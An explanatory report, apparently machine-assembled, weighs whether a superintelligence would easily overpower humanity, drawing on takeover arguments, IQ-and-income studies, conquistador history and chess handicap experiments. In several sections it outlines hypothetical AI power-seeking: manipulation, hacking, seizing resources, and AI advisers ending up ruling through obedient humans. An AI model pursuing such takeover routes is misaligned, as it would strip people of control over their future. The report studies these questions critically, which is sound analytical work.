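# Would a superintelligence easily dominate humans? Intelligence, resources, coordination and the physical world

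## What is meant by intelligence, power and easy domination?

A superintelligence is a hypothetical system, usually an AI system, that greatly exceeds the best human minds in nearly all cognitive tasks. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the word its best-known definition in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Since then, the concept has been central to a debate about AI takeover, the possibility that AI systems gain control over humanity's future against its will. People who worry about takeover disagree about when a superintelligence might arrive and what goals it would have. Many of them still assume, often without saying so, that humanity would stand little chance against it.

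Published arguments for the danger tend to focus mostly on motives. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, review one called the Problem of Power-Seeking, according to which advanced AI systems would probably seek power in dangerous ways as a means to their goals. In *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, the philosopher Leonard Dung gives a complete chain of premises: it is practically possible to build AI capable of disempowering humanity by 2100; if it is possible, someone will build it; giving such a system the right goals is a hard technical problem; and a system with the wrong goals will try to disempower people, because doing so is useful for a wide range of goals. Dung concludes that if AI is capable of disempowering humanity and tries to, humanity will lose its power.

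That last inference is safe only if "capable" already means "able to succeed against everyone who resists". Whether great intelligence amounts to such a capability therefore has to be settled in the opening premise, which Dung supports by citing the speed of AI progress and the level current systems have reached. Joseph Carlsmith (2021) is more explicit in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, where he gives a separate premise, with its own probability, that AI systems' power-seeking would scale up to the permanent disempowerment of nearly all of humanity.

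Written out as an argument, the assumption looks like this:

1. AI systems will far exceed human intelligence.
2. What limits human power is mainly limited intelligence.
3. So these AI systems will escape the limits that hold people back.
4. So they could overpower humanity, and easily.

Step 1 is a forecast about technology, which this report assumes for the sake of argument. It examines steps 2 to 4, none of which follows from step 1 alone. Step 2 is a claim about people, so someone could accept every prediction about AI and still reject it. The word "mainly" also matters, because if limited intelligence is the main constraint on people but not the only one, removing it leaves the next constraint, which may be almost as restrictive.

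### Three forms of superintelligence

Bostrom describes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system "across many very general domains" (topic page, Effective Altruism Forum). A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and can do intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot, much as people can do things that other animals cannot.

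The forms are good at different tasks. Katja Grace's chapter summary *Superintelligence 5* (2014) gives the example of finding a fact on the internet quickly. A person running at ten times normal speed would find it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching side by side would find it only a little sooner than one. Bostrom argues that each form could eventually produce the others, so in the long run all three can do the same tasks. This is plausible, but it assumes that the first system gets the time, hardware and freedom to build the next one.

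The argument that machines can outdo brains rests largely on physical comparisons. Carlsmith, following Bostrom, notes that neurons fire at most hundreds of times a second, while a modern processor runs at about two billion cycles a second. Nerve signals travel at hundreds of metres a second and optical signals at the speed of light. The brain runs on roughly 20 watts and has to fit inside a skull, whereas a supercomputer can fill a warehouse. Software is also far easier to copy and edit than a brain. These ratios compare components, and a processor cycle is not a thought, so a millionfold difference in signal speed does not mean thinking a million times faster. They do make step 1 easier to accept. In the speed form, the faster a system thinks, the slower the outside world becomes by comparison, because physical processes such as chemical reactions still take as long as they did before.

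### Intelligence and power

A common definition of intelligence is the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) recalls giving this definition in conversation. The other person objected that, by this standard, the most intelligent person alive is presumably Donald Trump, with Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin close behind, and Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived.

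The joke has a logical point. If intelligence is defined as the ability to get what one wants, then step 2, "greater intelligence brings greater power", is true by definition. But step 1 becomes harder to grant, because saying that AI will far exceed human intelligence then means that it will be far better than people at getting its way, which is the conclusion the argument is meant to prove. The evidence people offer for step 1, such as test scores, mathematical proofs and working code, is evidence of intelligence in the cognitive sense. An argument that uses this sense at step 1 and the goal-achieving sense at step 2 does not prove its conclusion.

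Patel considers defining intelligence instead as something like skill with abstract concepts and mental rotation of shapes. This gives the claim content, but it looks doubtful, since the most powerful people do not have the most of this skill. He writes, "The physicists are not running the world." He suspects, though he gives no data, that extreme power correlates even less with such intelligence than with height. He thinks power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to cooperate, and that the effect of intelligence is clearer in whole societies than in individuals.

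Readers of the essay fairly objected that intelligence could still contribute a lot to power even though the most powerful people are not the cleverest, since other traits such as charisma, ambition and risk tolerance matter too. One reader asked whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. A more fundamental objection is that skill with abstractions is too narrow a reading of "superintelligence", which by definition covers nearly all cognitive tasks, including judging an audience and timing a political move. Patel accepts that a digital mind could have whatever skills Trump has. He argues more narrowly that AI companies currently make their systems smarter by training them on economically valuable work such as coding, and that getting better at this work is not strongly correlated with power. This argument is relevant to which AI systems arrive first, but it is weaker when applied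 to a system that exceeds people at nearly everything, including politics.

The useful definition of intelligence lies between the two that Patel discusses. Intelligence is skill at learning, predicting, planning and solving problems, including social ones, where "solving" means working out what to do, not having the means to do it. Carlsmith defines it similarly. By "more intelligent" he means better at things like planning, learning, communicating and remembering, and he expressly excludes "achieving objectives". Power is the ability to bring about outcomes, including when others resist.

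Resources and affordances connect intelligence to power. Resources are what an agent can use, such as money, computing power, energy, materials, machines, and people who act for it. Affordances are the actions that a situation or a society leaves open to an agent, such as owning property, signing a contract or using the internet. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, write effective power as a function of six things: cognitive capability, autonomy, access to resources, delegated authority, coordination, and the surrounding institutions and controls. They don't specify the form of the function, so it is more a checklist than a model. One of their examples shows why it is useful to distinguish intelligence from power. Connecting an AI system to a database, or to a service that can execute its instructions, changes what the system can accomplish without changing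 the model's parameters.

### What it would mean to overpower humanity

"Power" is also ambiguous. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, an article for the *Philosophical Quarterly*, Adam Bales distinguishes power-to, the capacity to undertake a broad range of actions, from power-over, the ability to get others to do what they would not otherwise do. When one party holds illegitimate power over another, the other has thereby lost something, but one party can gain power-to without another losing any. For example, a researcher who develops a cure for cancer may grow rich and so become able to do more, while her patients, now healthy, can do more as well.

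The standard argument that AI systems will seek power concerns power-to, because money, energy and technology help with almost any goal. Going from "AI systems will become powerful" to "people will become powerless" therefore switches between two meanings of power, and Bales calls the simple form of the argument invalid. The move from step 3 to step 4 has the same gap. Escaping the limits that hold people back is a gain in power-to, but overpowering humanity requires power-over, or a use of power-to that leaves people with too little.

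Bales thinks the gap can be closed in two ways. In the first, an AI system might seek control over people to use their labour and to stop them from switching it off. This requires what he calls a Goldilocks zone, in which the system is strong enough to control people but still weak enough to need their work or be threatened by their resistance. This route also works most directly if the system gains more from force than from trade, which is far from certain, because people under attack would retaliate with whatever AI systems they still controlled and might find allies among rival systems. In the second, the system doesn't try to control people, but takes land, energy and materials for its own ends until too little remains for them. This route doesn't require a Goldilocks zone, but the system's goals must be so broad in scope that it never has enough resources.

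The results can differ in severity. Bales uses "domination" for illegitimate power over people, "incapacitation" for the loss of people's ability to build decent lives, and "disenfranchisement" for humanity's loss of influence over the course of civilisation. One can occur without another. In one of his scenarios, people keep Earth and live well on it while AI systems take the rest of the galaxy, which leaves humanity disenfranchised but not incapacitated. Takeover, meaning the loss of control over the future, is closest to disenfranchisement. Bales restricts "takeover" to cases in which AI systems actively seize power. This excludes two other dangers, a human group using AI to rule everyone else and a world that slowly grows too complex for people to steer.

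In his article, he assumes that AI systems will acquire substantial power and examines what would follow, so he takes for granted much of what steps 2 and 3 are meant to establish. Even with that assumption, he finds that the most radical forms of disempowerment require extremely strong forms of AI empowerment. He considers the case relatively strong if the assumptions of Bostrom and of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prominent writer on AI risk, are correct, but he regards the existing arguments for those assumptions as speculative.

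Bostrom calls a lead large enough to achieve complete world domination a decisive strategic advantage. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* page adds that this depends on circumstances, since a technology that could have conquered the world of the year 1000 might achieve little now. It also says that dominating the world may be much harder than destroying it, because a ruler has to withstand later attacks too. In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, Pimpale proposes a more testable definition, under which an actor has the advantage if it can, and plausibly would, stop all others from developing stronger technology than its own while continuing to develop its own. Against a nuclear-armed state, this means removing its ability or its will to strike back, or making the counterstrike harmless. The early Cold War shows why the definition includes willingness. When only the United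 States had practical atomic weapons, some senior officers urged a preventive war, but Eisenhower recoiled from the number of people it would kill. An AI system might lack that scruple, but it would still need the ability to stop its rivals.

### Limits of the thinker and limits of the situation

Step 2 is the claim that human power is limited mainly by limited intelligence. Testing it requires knowing which human limits come from weak thinking. If a flawless thinker took a person's place, with the same information, money and standing with other people, some obstacles would vanish at once and others would remain unchanged.

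The obstacles that vanish are the thinker's own limits: slow thought, small memory, bias, fatigue and lapses of attention. For example, a scientist may overlook a paper that would have saved her a year, or a tired general may misread a report. Step 1 more or less guarantees that a superintelligence would be far less affected by these limits.

The remaining obstacles are limits of the situation: missing data, slow experiments, scarce materials, lack of permission or trust, and opponents who respond. If a drug's effect appears only after five years, the flawless thinker has to wait to learn what it is. A bank may refuse him a loan for a sound plan because it has no reason to believe him. Pimpale records the same objection to decisive strategic advantage, that a new weapon may need large amounts of energy and slow physical experiments, and may then fail in the field.

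Sorting the limits by where they come from doesn't settle how far intelligence can work around them. A better theory can make some experiments unnecessary, and a persuasive speaker can win people's trust. Proponents of step 2 can therefore accept the second list and argue that a superintelligence would get past most of the limits on it. They can also point out, correctly, that slow experiments and scarce materials hamper the humans defending against it too. Limits of the situation therefore protect people only where they constrain the AI system more than they constrain people, or where people already hold what is scarce. At the outset, people do hold most of what is scarce, including the factories, the armies and the legal authority.

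Failure to coordinate has causes on both lists. People misunderstand each other, forget what they agreed and misjudge what others will do, and better minds would make fewer of these mistakes. But two states with perfectly rational leaders may still fail to disarm if their interests conflict, or if neither can check that the other has kept its word.

### Four strengths of the claim

The claim that a superintelligence would defeat humanity can mean, from weakest to strongest, that it would have an advantage, that it would win eventually, that it would win quickly, or that it would win from almost any starting position. People often treat evidence for a weaker version as if it supported a stronger one.

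The more intelligent side can have an advantage and still lose. An advantage means only that this side does better, other things equal, which few people on any side of the debate deny.

A superintelligence would win in the end if its advantage accumulated until it outweighed whatever people started with. This might take decades and involve much trade and bargaining. Even a slow win is enough for serious concern. Carlsmith puts less weight than some other writers on a very rapid jump in capabilities or on a single actor dominating the world, but he still put the chance of an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070 at about 5 per cent, and in 2022 he raised it to more than 10 per cent.

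A quick win would deprive people of the chance to notice, learn and respond. In the discussion under Grace (2014), *Superintelligence 7*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano imagines a company whose share of the world's resources jumps from 0.01 per cent to 90 per cent because what it owns suddenly becomes what matters most. He thinks this is unlikely, and that the change would not matter much if it were slow. Pimpale expects systems descended from today's large language models to take months or years to become strongly superintelligent, with several projects advancing together, which makes a decisive lead for any one of them less likely.

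In the strongest version of the claim, the starting position hardly matters: a system with no money, no machines and a few human contacts would win as surely as one that already ran a country's industry. One estimate in the thread under Grace is that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. Christiano answers that even this would give it only a modest fraction of world output, and that a 1,000-fold gain would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. Another participant objects that a system might be able to take over by controlling the main armies, without most of the economy, and that it could steal resources instead of earning them. Christiano replies that theft works only for someone better at it than everyone else, and that a firm growing rich so fast is more likely to have its assets confiscated.

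In step 4, "easily" usually has both of the stronger meanings, that a superintelligence would dominate humans quickly and that it would do so almost regardless of its starting position. The second matters more in practice because it implies that keeping AI systems away from money, weapons and networks achieves almost nothing. If the starting position does matter, those restrictions could decide the outcome.

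## Why expect the more intelligent side to win, and does human history agree?

People who expect a superintelligence to win easily usually start from what intelligence has done for humans. In *The Power of Intelligence* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that charm, money and guns are all products of intelligence, since charm comes from the brain and human minds invented money and guns. He is responding to people who hear "intelligence" and picture a bright but unworldly professor who loses to anyone with those advantages.

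Carlsmith points out that no other species controls its surroundings well enough to build anything like Tokyo, the Large Hadron Collider or Utah's huge Bingham Canyon copper mine. He thinks something about human minds is central to explaining this, though he adds that people use their minds together, within a culture and technology that they inherit as well as create. He also thinks human abilities are nowhere near any hard limit. If minds like ours can do this much, agents with far better ones might change the world as drastically again. He compares building such agents to playing with fire.

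In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom lists six "cognitive superpowers", tasks at which a system might far exceed people: improving its own intelligence, planning strategy, manipulating people, hacking, researching technology, and doing economically productive work. A system that starts as software could use these skills to gain other resources. Hacking could bring it computing power, manipulation could bring it people who act for it, and paid work could bring it money for materials. A system that was good enough at improving itself could develop the other five skills. Bostrom also suggests that the gap between a superintelligence and a human would be more like the gap between an average person and a beetle or a worm than the gap between a scientific genius and an average person.

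The fullest popular statement of the case is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They describe intelligence as predicting and steering the world, and they call their chapter on the conflict "We'd Lose". In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, on the book's website, they add that strong superiority on just one or two dimensions may be enough for a decisive advantage, because groups of people have repeatedly gained a great deal from fairly small leads in science, technology and planning. A reviewer for Lawfare was less convinced, and listed whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity among three questions that the book leaves open.

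### Predicting the winner without the moves

Yudkowsky argues that we can predict that a superintelligence would win without knowing how. An amateur playing Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, can predict that Kasparov will win, even though an amateur who could predict his moves would play as well as he does. The EA Forum post *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* gives a more extreme example, in which all the world's grandmasters work together on one move a day against the chess program AlphaZero. Its author would bet his life savings that AlphaZero would win 100 games before they won one. He notes that nobody has run this experiment.

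In chess, the Elo rating system puts numbers on such predictions. A player rated *d* points below the opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(*d*/400)), where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal puts his own rating at about 1100. By this formula, he would score roughly 1 point in 500 games against a master rated 2200, and 1 in 24,000 against Magnus Carlsen, whose rating he gives as 2853. He adds that his real chances against Carlsen would depend more on whether Carlsen was drunk than on the ratings.

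Yudkowsky is right that people's failure to think of a way for a superintelligence to beat them is poor evidence that no such way exists. But the confidence about Kasparov is based on thousands of earlier games that began from the same position and followed the same rules. There is no such record for contests between humanity and a superintelligence, and the two sides would not start equal, so chess with a handicap is a closer comparison than ordinary chess. Applying the chess prediction to these contests requires some reason to believe that the contest for control of the world rewards intelligence about as reliably as chess rewards chess skill. The obvious place to look for one is in past contests between species, between people and between societies.

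### Humans and other apes

The most common argument for expecting the more intelligent side to win compares humans with chimpanzees. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* says that humans are a bit like chimpanzees but substantially smarter, and that humans now control the future of life on Earth, including that of chimpanzees. Physical ability can't explain this control. Scientific American's *2 Mental Abilities Separate Humans from Animals* points out that other animals are stronger and faster and have sharper senses. If a modest difference in brains gave humans control over chimpanzees, a larger one could give machines control over us.

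Carlsmith calls this argument "suggestive, but far from airtight". He notes that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled their fate. Grace (2022) similarly observes in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* that elephants do not rule over gnats. So among animals, the more intelligent species does not generally dominate the less intelligent one. Humans are an exception, and explaining their dominance requires something more specific than "greater intelligence".

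Grace thinks the explanation is that people share their discoveries, which accumulate over time. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in twenty-first-century America. Alice might struggle all day for a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the oceans, along with furniture, electronics and information. Much of Bob's power comes from the intelligence of Alice and everyone who lived between them, rather than his own. Bob also benefits from better coordination, since he has banks and instant messaging, while Alice had only occasional meetings of tribes. Grace adds that geniuses in Bob's society live much like everybody else.

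The main source for this view is *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, which Grace cites, though she says she had not read it. Henrich collects cases in which intelligent, well-equipped people died in places where local people lived well. In 1861 the explorers Burke and Wills ran out of supplies in the Australian interior and tried to live on nardoo, a fern that Aboriginal people ate there. They didn't know all the steps that make it safe, and they died. Aboriginal people had developed that knowledge over many generations, and a few clever men could not recreate it in the weeks they had. Carlsmith also draws on Henrich, and accepts that a single human without help or education would plausibly do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. The historian Yuval Noah Harari puts more weight on cooperation. In a passage from *Sapiens* that Farnam Street quotes,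 he attributes human dominance to people's ability to cooperate flexibly with countless strangers.

The timing of humanity's rise in power fits these accounts better than an explanation based on individual brainpower. Vinding (2020) observes in *Chimps, Humans, and AI* that the leap in human abilities did not come soon after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. David Chapman argues in *Better without AI* that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years, and that important technologies began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago. He thinks the surge in power since the industrial revolution almost certainly did not come from a rise in innate intelligence. "No more powerful" is probably too strong, since early humans had fire and spears and had spread over most of the world before they farmed. Still, human power has grown enormously while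 human brains have stayed about the same, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that limited intelligence is the main thing holding people back.

Intelligence still matters. Chimpanzees have had as long as humans to build up a culture and have nothing comparable, so some minimum ability to learn, speak and teach must have come first. The opening post of the online discussion *Why should we assume that vastly increased intelligence results in vastly increased power?* treats this minimum as a threshold that a species crosses only once. On this view, humans were just intelligent enough for complex language, and language let them pool what they knew. An AI system would be more intelligent than humans, but it would not have the advantage over them that a species with language has over one without. Vinding adds, correctly, that people, unlike chimpanzees, have game theory, evolutionary theory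 and physics, which apply to any possible mind. But this knowledge offers limited protection, just as someone who knows the rules and theory of chess still loses to a much better player.

The best reply to the argument from culture is that an AI system can inherit our culture by training on much of what humanity has written. This puts it in a very different position from a lone genius in the wild, who is helpless without a culture to draw on. A participant in the same discussion points out that a copy of Wikipedia takes up about 20 gigabytes. Grace largely concedes the point. Her best guess is that AI systems easily do better than people at extracting information from humanity's stock and at coordinating, which would make their position even stronger than a comparison of individual intelligence suggests.

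An AI system doesn't automatically get the part of human culture that nobody has written down. People copy habits from one another and inherit objects with knowledge built into them. Grace notes that a factory's owner benefits from the thinking of the people who designed it, even if nobody could reconstruct that thinking from documents. Reading also doesn't give an AI system the standing that lets a person use what society offers. A citizen, an employee and a president all have access to roughly the same libraries, but they differ hugely in what they can get done.

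Grace also thinks people often compare one AI system with one human and then expect the system to achieve what took a whole society. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, needed about a hundred thousand people for several years, even with John von Neumann, one of the most gifted scientists of the century, among them. So we should not expect a system somewhat cleverer than a person to invent better weapons alone. Grace estimates that this expectation is off by a factor of about a hundred thousand. A system twice as clever as any human could buy a larger share of the technology already available to everyone, but it would not get technology twice as good.

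Grace's argument works best for the systems she has in mind, which are only somewhat more capable than the most capable human. Even for these systems, she allows for exceptions such as mathematics, where a society may be able to solve only what its best mathematicians can solve. A system slightly better than the best mathematician would then surpass all of humanity in that field. She also accepts that AI systems with the combined ability of a million modern civilisations could probably take over, at least in this century. The intelligence of a single system therefore matters less than how much cognitive work AI systems do in total, and how much of that work goes into gaining power.

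### Differences among people

If limited intelligence is the main thing holding people back, the most intelligent people should have much more power than everyone else. Money is an imperfect measure of power, but it is easy to count. Grace says that people with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. The figures come from a study by Jay Zagorsky, an economist at Ohio State University. According to the university's *You Don't Have To Be Smart To Be Rich, Study Finds* (2007), he used a long-running national survey to compare 7,403 Americans' scores on a military aptitude test with the income and wealth they reported in 2004, when most were around forty. Each extra IQ point went with $202 to $616 more income a year, and multiplying by 30 points gives Grace's range. The abstract of the published paper, *Do you have to be smart to be rich?* (Zagorsky,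 2007), gives the lower figure as $234, which would make the range start at about $7,000.

The correlation between test scores and later income in these data was 0.30, according to Macmillan's *Smart and rich?*, a textbook figure based on the study. In a simple linear model, the scores therefore account for 9 per cent of the variation in income (0.30 squared). Zagorsky found no statistically distinguishable relationship between IQ and wealth. Among people who scored above 125, 6 per cent had credit cards at their limit and 11 per cent had missed bill payments.

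A sample of seven thousand ordinary Americans contains few people with real power. Sweden has better data on them, because for decades almost every Swedish man took a cognitive test at conscription, at about 18, and researchers can link the results to later careers. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Marc Keuschnigg, Arnout van de Rijt and Thijs Bol, 2023) used these data to study 59,000 men. Average ability rose strongly with wages up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at about one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1 per cent of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them.

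*Are CEOs born leaders?* (Renée Adams, Matti Keloharju and Samuli Knüpfer, 2018) found that the median chief executive of a large Swedish company was in the top 17 per cent of men for cognitive ability. This is well above average, but about one man in six scores at least as high. *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Ernesto Dal Bó, Frederico Finan, Olle Folke and colleagues, 2017) similarly found that elected Swedish politicians were on average clearly more able than the people they represented. This agrees with Grace's description of elected representatives as slightly shifted upwards, not radically different.

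These studies cover only men, and the conscription test used a nine-point scale that can't distinguish the very able from the extraordinary. The scale can't fully explain the plateau, though, because the average top earner scored well below its maximum. More likely, intelligence helps people qualify for well-paid or powerful positions, such as running a large company. Since many people are clever enough for these few positions, family background, personality, luck and earlier success would then matter more than intelligence in determining who gets them.

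Defenders of the claim reply that this evidence covers only a very narrow range of intelligence. In the discussion of *Why should we assume...*, one participant writes that people are all at about the same level compared with Gila monsters, so unsurprisingly other resources decide which people win. A superintelligence would be more like Einstein learning chess against five-year-olds, who might lose the first few games but wouldn't keep losing. Bostrom makes the same point when he compares people with beetles.

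Grace doubts that the human range is so narrow, and her evidence again comes from chess. The best and worst human players are about 2,000 rating points apart. Amateur play is perhaps 400 to 2,800 points above random moves, though she takes this estimate from guesses on a question-and-answer site. So the best and worst players differ by about as much as a weak player differs from one who moves at random. Chess programs also took about four decades to cross the human range, reaching amateur level in the 1950s and the world champion's level only in 1997.

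Stockfish 14, a leading chess program, has an estimated rating of 3549 according to titotal, about 700 points above Carlsen's. Carlsen could expect to score less than 2 per cent of the points against it, but the gap between them is much smaller than the gap between Carlsen and a keen amateur. The human range in chess is therefore wide. But much of the gap between a champion and a beginner comes from study, so the spread in general intelligence could be far narrower than the spread in chess ratings.

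The two sides are partly arguing about different claims. One is about whether limited intelligence is the main limit on human power. Differences among people are the right evidence on that, and they suggest that it isn't. The other is about what would happen far outside the human range, and a plateau among Swedish earners doesn't show that the plateau would continue there.

The post that began the discussion suggests that nobody has enough information to predict the outcome of most important decisions, so a vastly better mind might choose an action with a 48 per cent chance of success where a person would choose one with 45 per cent. This advantage matters more when the decision recurs often. Three percentage points could make a trader very rich over ten thousand independent bets, but they would hardly help someone attempting a coup, who usually gets one try. A superintelligence would therefore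 do much better with many small gains that nobody resists than with one open attack, unless its advantage in the attack were far larger.

### Differences among nations

IQ scores seem to matter much more for whole countries than for individuals. Patel cites the economist Garett Jones, who has long argued that a person's IQ correlates only modestly with income, while a country's average IQ correlates strongly with how well the country does. The explanation is that much of the benefit of intelligence goes to other people. Patel's example is Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine but died in poverty, while Britain, which had many people like him, built a global empire.

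Jones suggests several ways this could happen. People with higher scores tend to be more patient, and so save more, and they are more likely to cooperate. Complex production also needs many people who rarely make mistakes, because one bad component can ruin the whole product. Some of the evidence on cooperation comes from *Are smarter groups more cooperative?* (2008), which compared experiments at different American universities. Students repeatedly played the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating, but both do better if both cooperate than if both cheat. Students cooperated 5 to 8 per cent more often for every 100 points on their university's average SAT score.

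The national data are much weaker. Most comparisons go back to a collection of average IQ scores by Richard Lynn and Tatu Vanhanen, and critics have shown that many of its figures rest on small or unrepresentative samples. For some countries the compilers had no data and used the scores of neighbouring ones. They put the average for sub-Saharan Africa below 70, but a systematic review by Jelte Wicherts, Conor Dolan and Han van der Maas (2010) found an average of about 82. Causation is also uncertain. Wealth pays for schools, food and medicine, which raise test scores, so rich countries would score higher even if intelligence did nothing for growth. Scores also rose a great deal in many countries during the twentieth century, which suggests that they partly reflect the conditions a society provides.

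If Jones is still right about the pattern, the power of intelligence shows up mainly in large groups that trade and cooperate, which fits the explanation from culture. Patel concludes that automated firms outcompeting everyone else in ordinary capitalist ways is a likelier danger, or at least a likelier future, than a single AI outthinking the world. His critics answer that many cooperating copies of one AI system could themselves be a large group of this kind. Trevithick did not control what happened to his inventions, so they made other people rich. An AI system whose work belongs to a company starts in a similar position.

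### The conquistadors

Among people and nations, superior ability mostly takes effect slowly, but conquest can be fast. The best-known historical argument for a quick AI takeover relies on fast conquests. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI development, made it in AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*. He was answering people who believed that an AI system would need more power than the rest of the world combined, an assumption close to the one behind Christiano's arithmetic about a company's share of world output. Kokotajlo thinks conquest doesn't work that way. In the early sixteenth century, three small groups from Spain and Portugal each defeated far larger and richer opponents within a few years.

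| | Hernán Cortés | Francisco Pizarro | Afonso de Albuquerque |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Aztec Empire, several million people | Inca Empire, larger still | Main trading ports of the Indian Ocean |
| Invaders | About 500 men and 13 horses in 1519; about 1,000 men by 1521 | 168 soldiers in 1532 | Usually about 1,000 men |
| Local allies | 80,000–200,000 warriors at the final assault | Some of the Inca generals, later a puppet emperor | Local rulers and forces, often crucial |
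| Epidemic | Smallpox, from 1520 | Under way on arrival | Played no part |
| Existing divisions | Cities that resented Aztec rule | Civil war between two brothers | Rivalries among local powers |
| Time taken | About two years | Emperor captured at once; full control by 1572 | Plan of 1506, complete by 1513 |

Kokotajlo considers the invaders' technology important but not overwhelming. Steel armour, horses and gunpowder were new to the Aztecs and Incas, but an armoured man could still die and gunpowder was scarce. In several battles, Afonso's enemies had more cannons than he did. Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them all his equipment, trained them to use it and left, even though they would have known the country far better than the Spaniards did. He guesses that they would have lacked the invaders' strategic and diplomatic cunning,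 which came from experience. The Portuguese had spent a century seizing ports along the African coast, and Pizarro could learn from Cortés.

The most common objection is that disease was the main cause of the Spanish conquests. Matthew Barnett, a commenter on the AI Impacts post, argued that smallpox destroyed the Aztec chain of command before the final assault. In the Inca Empire, it killed the emperor and his successor before Pizarro arrived, setting off the civil war that Pizarro exploited. Barnett also pointed to Africa, whose peoples had immunity to Old World diseases. Europeans failed to conquer most of it until the late nineteenth century, although many African states had no better technology than the Aztecs and Incas.

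Kokotajlo at first accepted the caveat that such conquests happen "in times of chaos & disruption", but withdrew it after reading three long history books. He has a good case on Mexico. He notes that smallpox came with the Spanish force sent to arrest Cortés, who had by then entered the capital and taken the emperor hostage. The disease also struck Cortés's allies, and the last battle for the city was still long and fierce. His case is weaker for Peru, where the epidemic and the civil war came before the conquest. Afonso had no help from disease, but his aim was the most modest, since he wanted ports rather than empires. He also had better ships than his opponents and more support from home.

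Historians have raised a deeper objection by questioning who did the conquering. In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), Matthew Restall calls the story of a handful of exceptional men a myth, and stresses disease, steel weapons and above all divisions among the native peoples. On Kokotajlo's own figures, Spaniards made up only about one in 80 to one in 200 of the army that attacked Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital. The rest, Tlaxcalans and others, were fighting an old enemy for their own reasons and could have seen the Spaniards as useful recruits. The evidence for Cortés's brilliance is also suspect, because much of it comes from his own accounts. Gardiner observes in *The Aztec Empire* that the conquerors' letters and memoirs recast an exploitative project as a just war.

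The conquistadors had quite a few failures, although Kokotajlo says they did not have many and denies that he picked only the successes. Pánfilo de Narváez took about 300 men inland in Florida in 1528, and four survived. The Spaniards needed until 1697 to conquer the last independent Maya kingdom, and the Mapuche in southern Chile kept their independence until the nineteenth century. These peoples had no single emperor to seize. The Aztec and Inca empires fell faster partly because each had a central ruler whom a few armed men could capture and many subjects who wanted him gone. Humanity today has plenty of internal enemies for an outsider to exploit, but no single ruler to capture.

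Each case is weaker evidence about intelligence than it first appears. In Mexico, technology kept the Spaniards alive and diplomacy gave them an army, but the diplomacy worked because so many people already hated the Aztecs. In Peru, the decisive act was an ambush of a kind familiar to the Spaniards but new to the Incas. In the Indian Ocean, where weapons were closest to equal, the Portuguese had better ships and long practice. Nobody has shown that the invaders were more intelligent than the people they defeated, and Kokotajlo does not claim it. He says "perhaps" an advantage in intelligence would give an AI system the same benefits as an advantage in experience. The analogy depends on that step, and the history can't support it, because in all three cases the invaders' advantage came from things they had inherited or already done.

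He fairly answers that if the conquistadors won without being any cleverer, then small groups can win without that advantage, and an AI system that was also cleverer would be more dangerous still. This defeats the idea that an attacker must be stronger than all its opponents at the start, but it doesn't show that the starting position hardly matters. The conquistadors came with bodies, swords and a king whose name got them an audience, and the people they met had no idea what the Spanish could do. That last advantage faded. A few years after Pizarro's ambush, the Inca ruler Manco escaped from Spanish control, raised a rebellion and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements, though he failed to retake the capital.

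Kokotajlo imagines that the precedent could repeat through a war between two groups of people, one with AI advisers and one without, rather than a war between humans and robots. The group with advisers wins, and by the end the advisers have become the real rulers, using the people who obey them to put down those who do not. An AI system that took this route would not need miraculous weapons or its own army, but it would need many people to keep following its advice.

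## How large a material disadvantage can greater skill overcome?

In chess, a strong player can give a weaker one a fair game by starting without one or more pieces, a handicap called piece odds. Players count material in points: 1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen, so each side normally starts with 39. Players can repeat an unequal position hundreds of times and count the wins, which is impossible with a historical conflict such as the conquest of Mexico. This lets them measure how much material a given advantage in skill is worth.

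Elo ratings measure chess skill. The winner of a game gains rating points and the loser loses them, with more points changing hands after a surprising result. Over many games, the ratings settle at values that predict results. A player rated 400 points lower can expect to score 1 game point for every 10 the opponent scores, and each further 400 rating points multiplies this ratio by ten. titotal is rated about 1100, which is 2,449 points below Stockfish 14. Dividing by 400 gives 6.12, and 10^6.12 is about 1.3 million, so he could expect about one win in 1.3 million games. He thinks his real chance is lower still, roughly the chance of stumbling on a bug in the program.

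### An amateur against Stockfish

In 2023, titotal played Stockfish at several handicaps to find out how much material would make up for this gap. When Stockfish started without its queen, he lost only one game in ten. When it started without its two bishops, he won about half. When it started without one rook, he lost about 20 games in a row before his first draw, and played about 30 more before his first win, a win rate of about 2 per cent. With only an extra knight, he lost every time.

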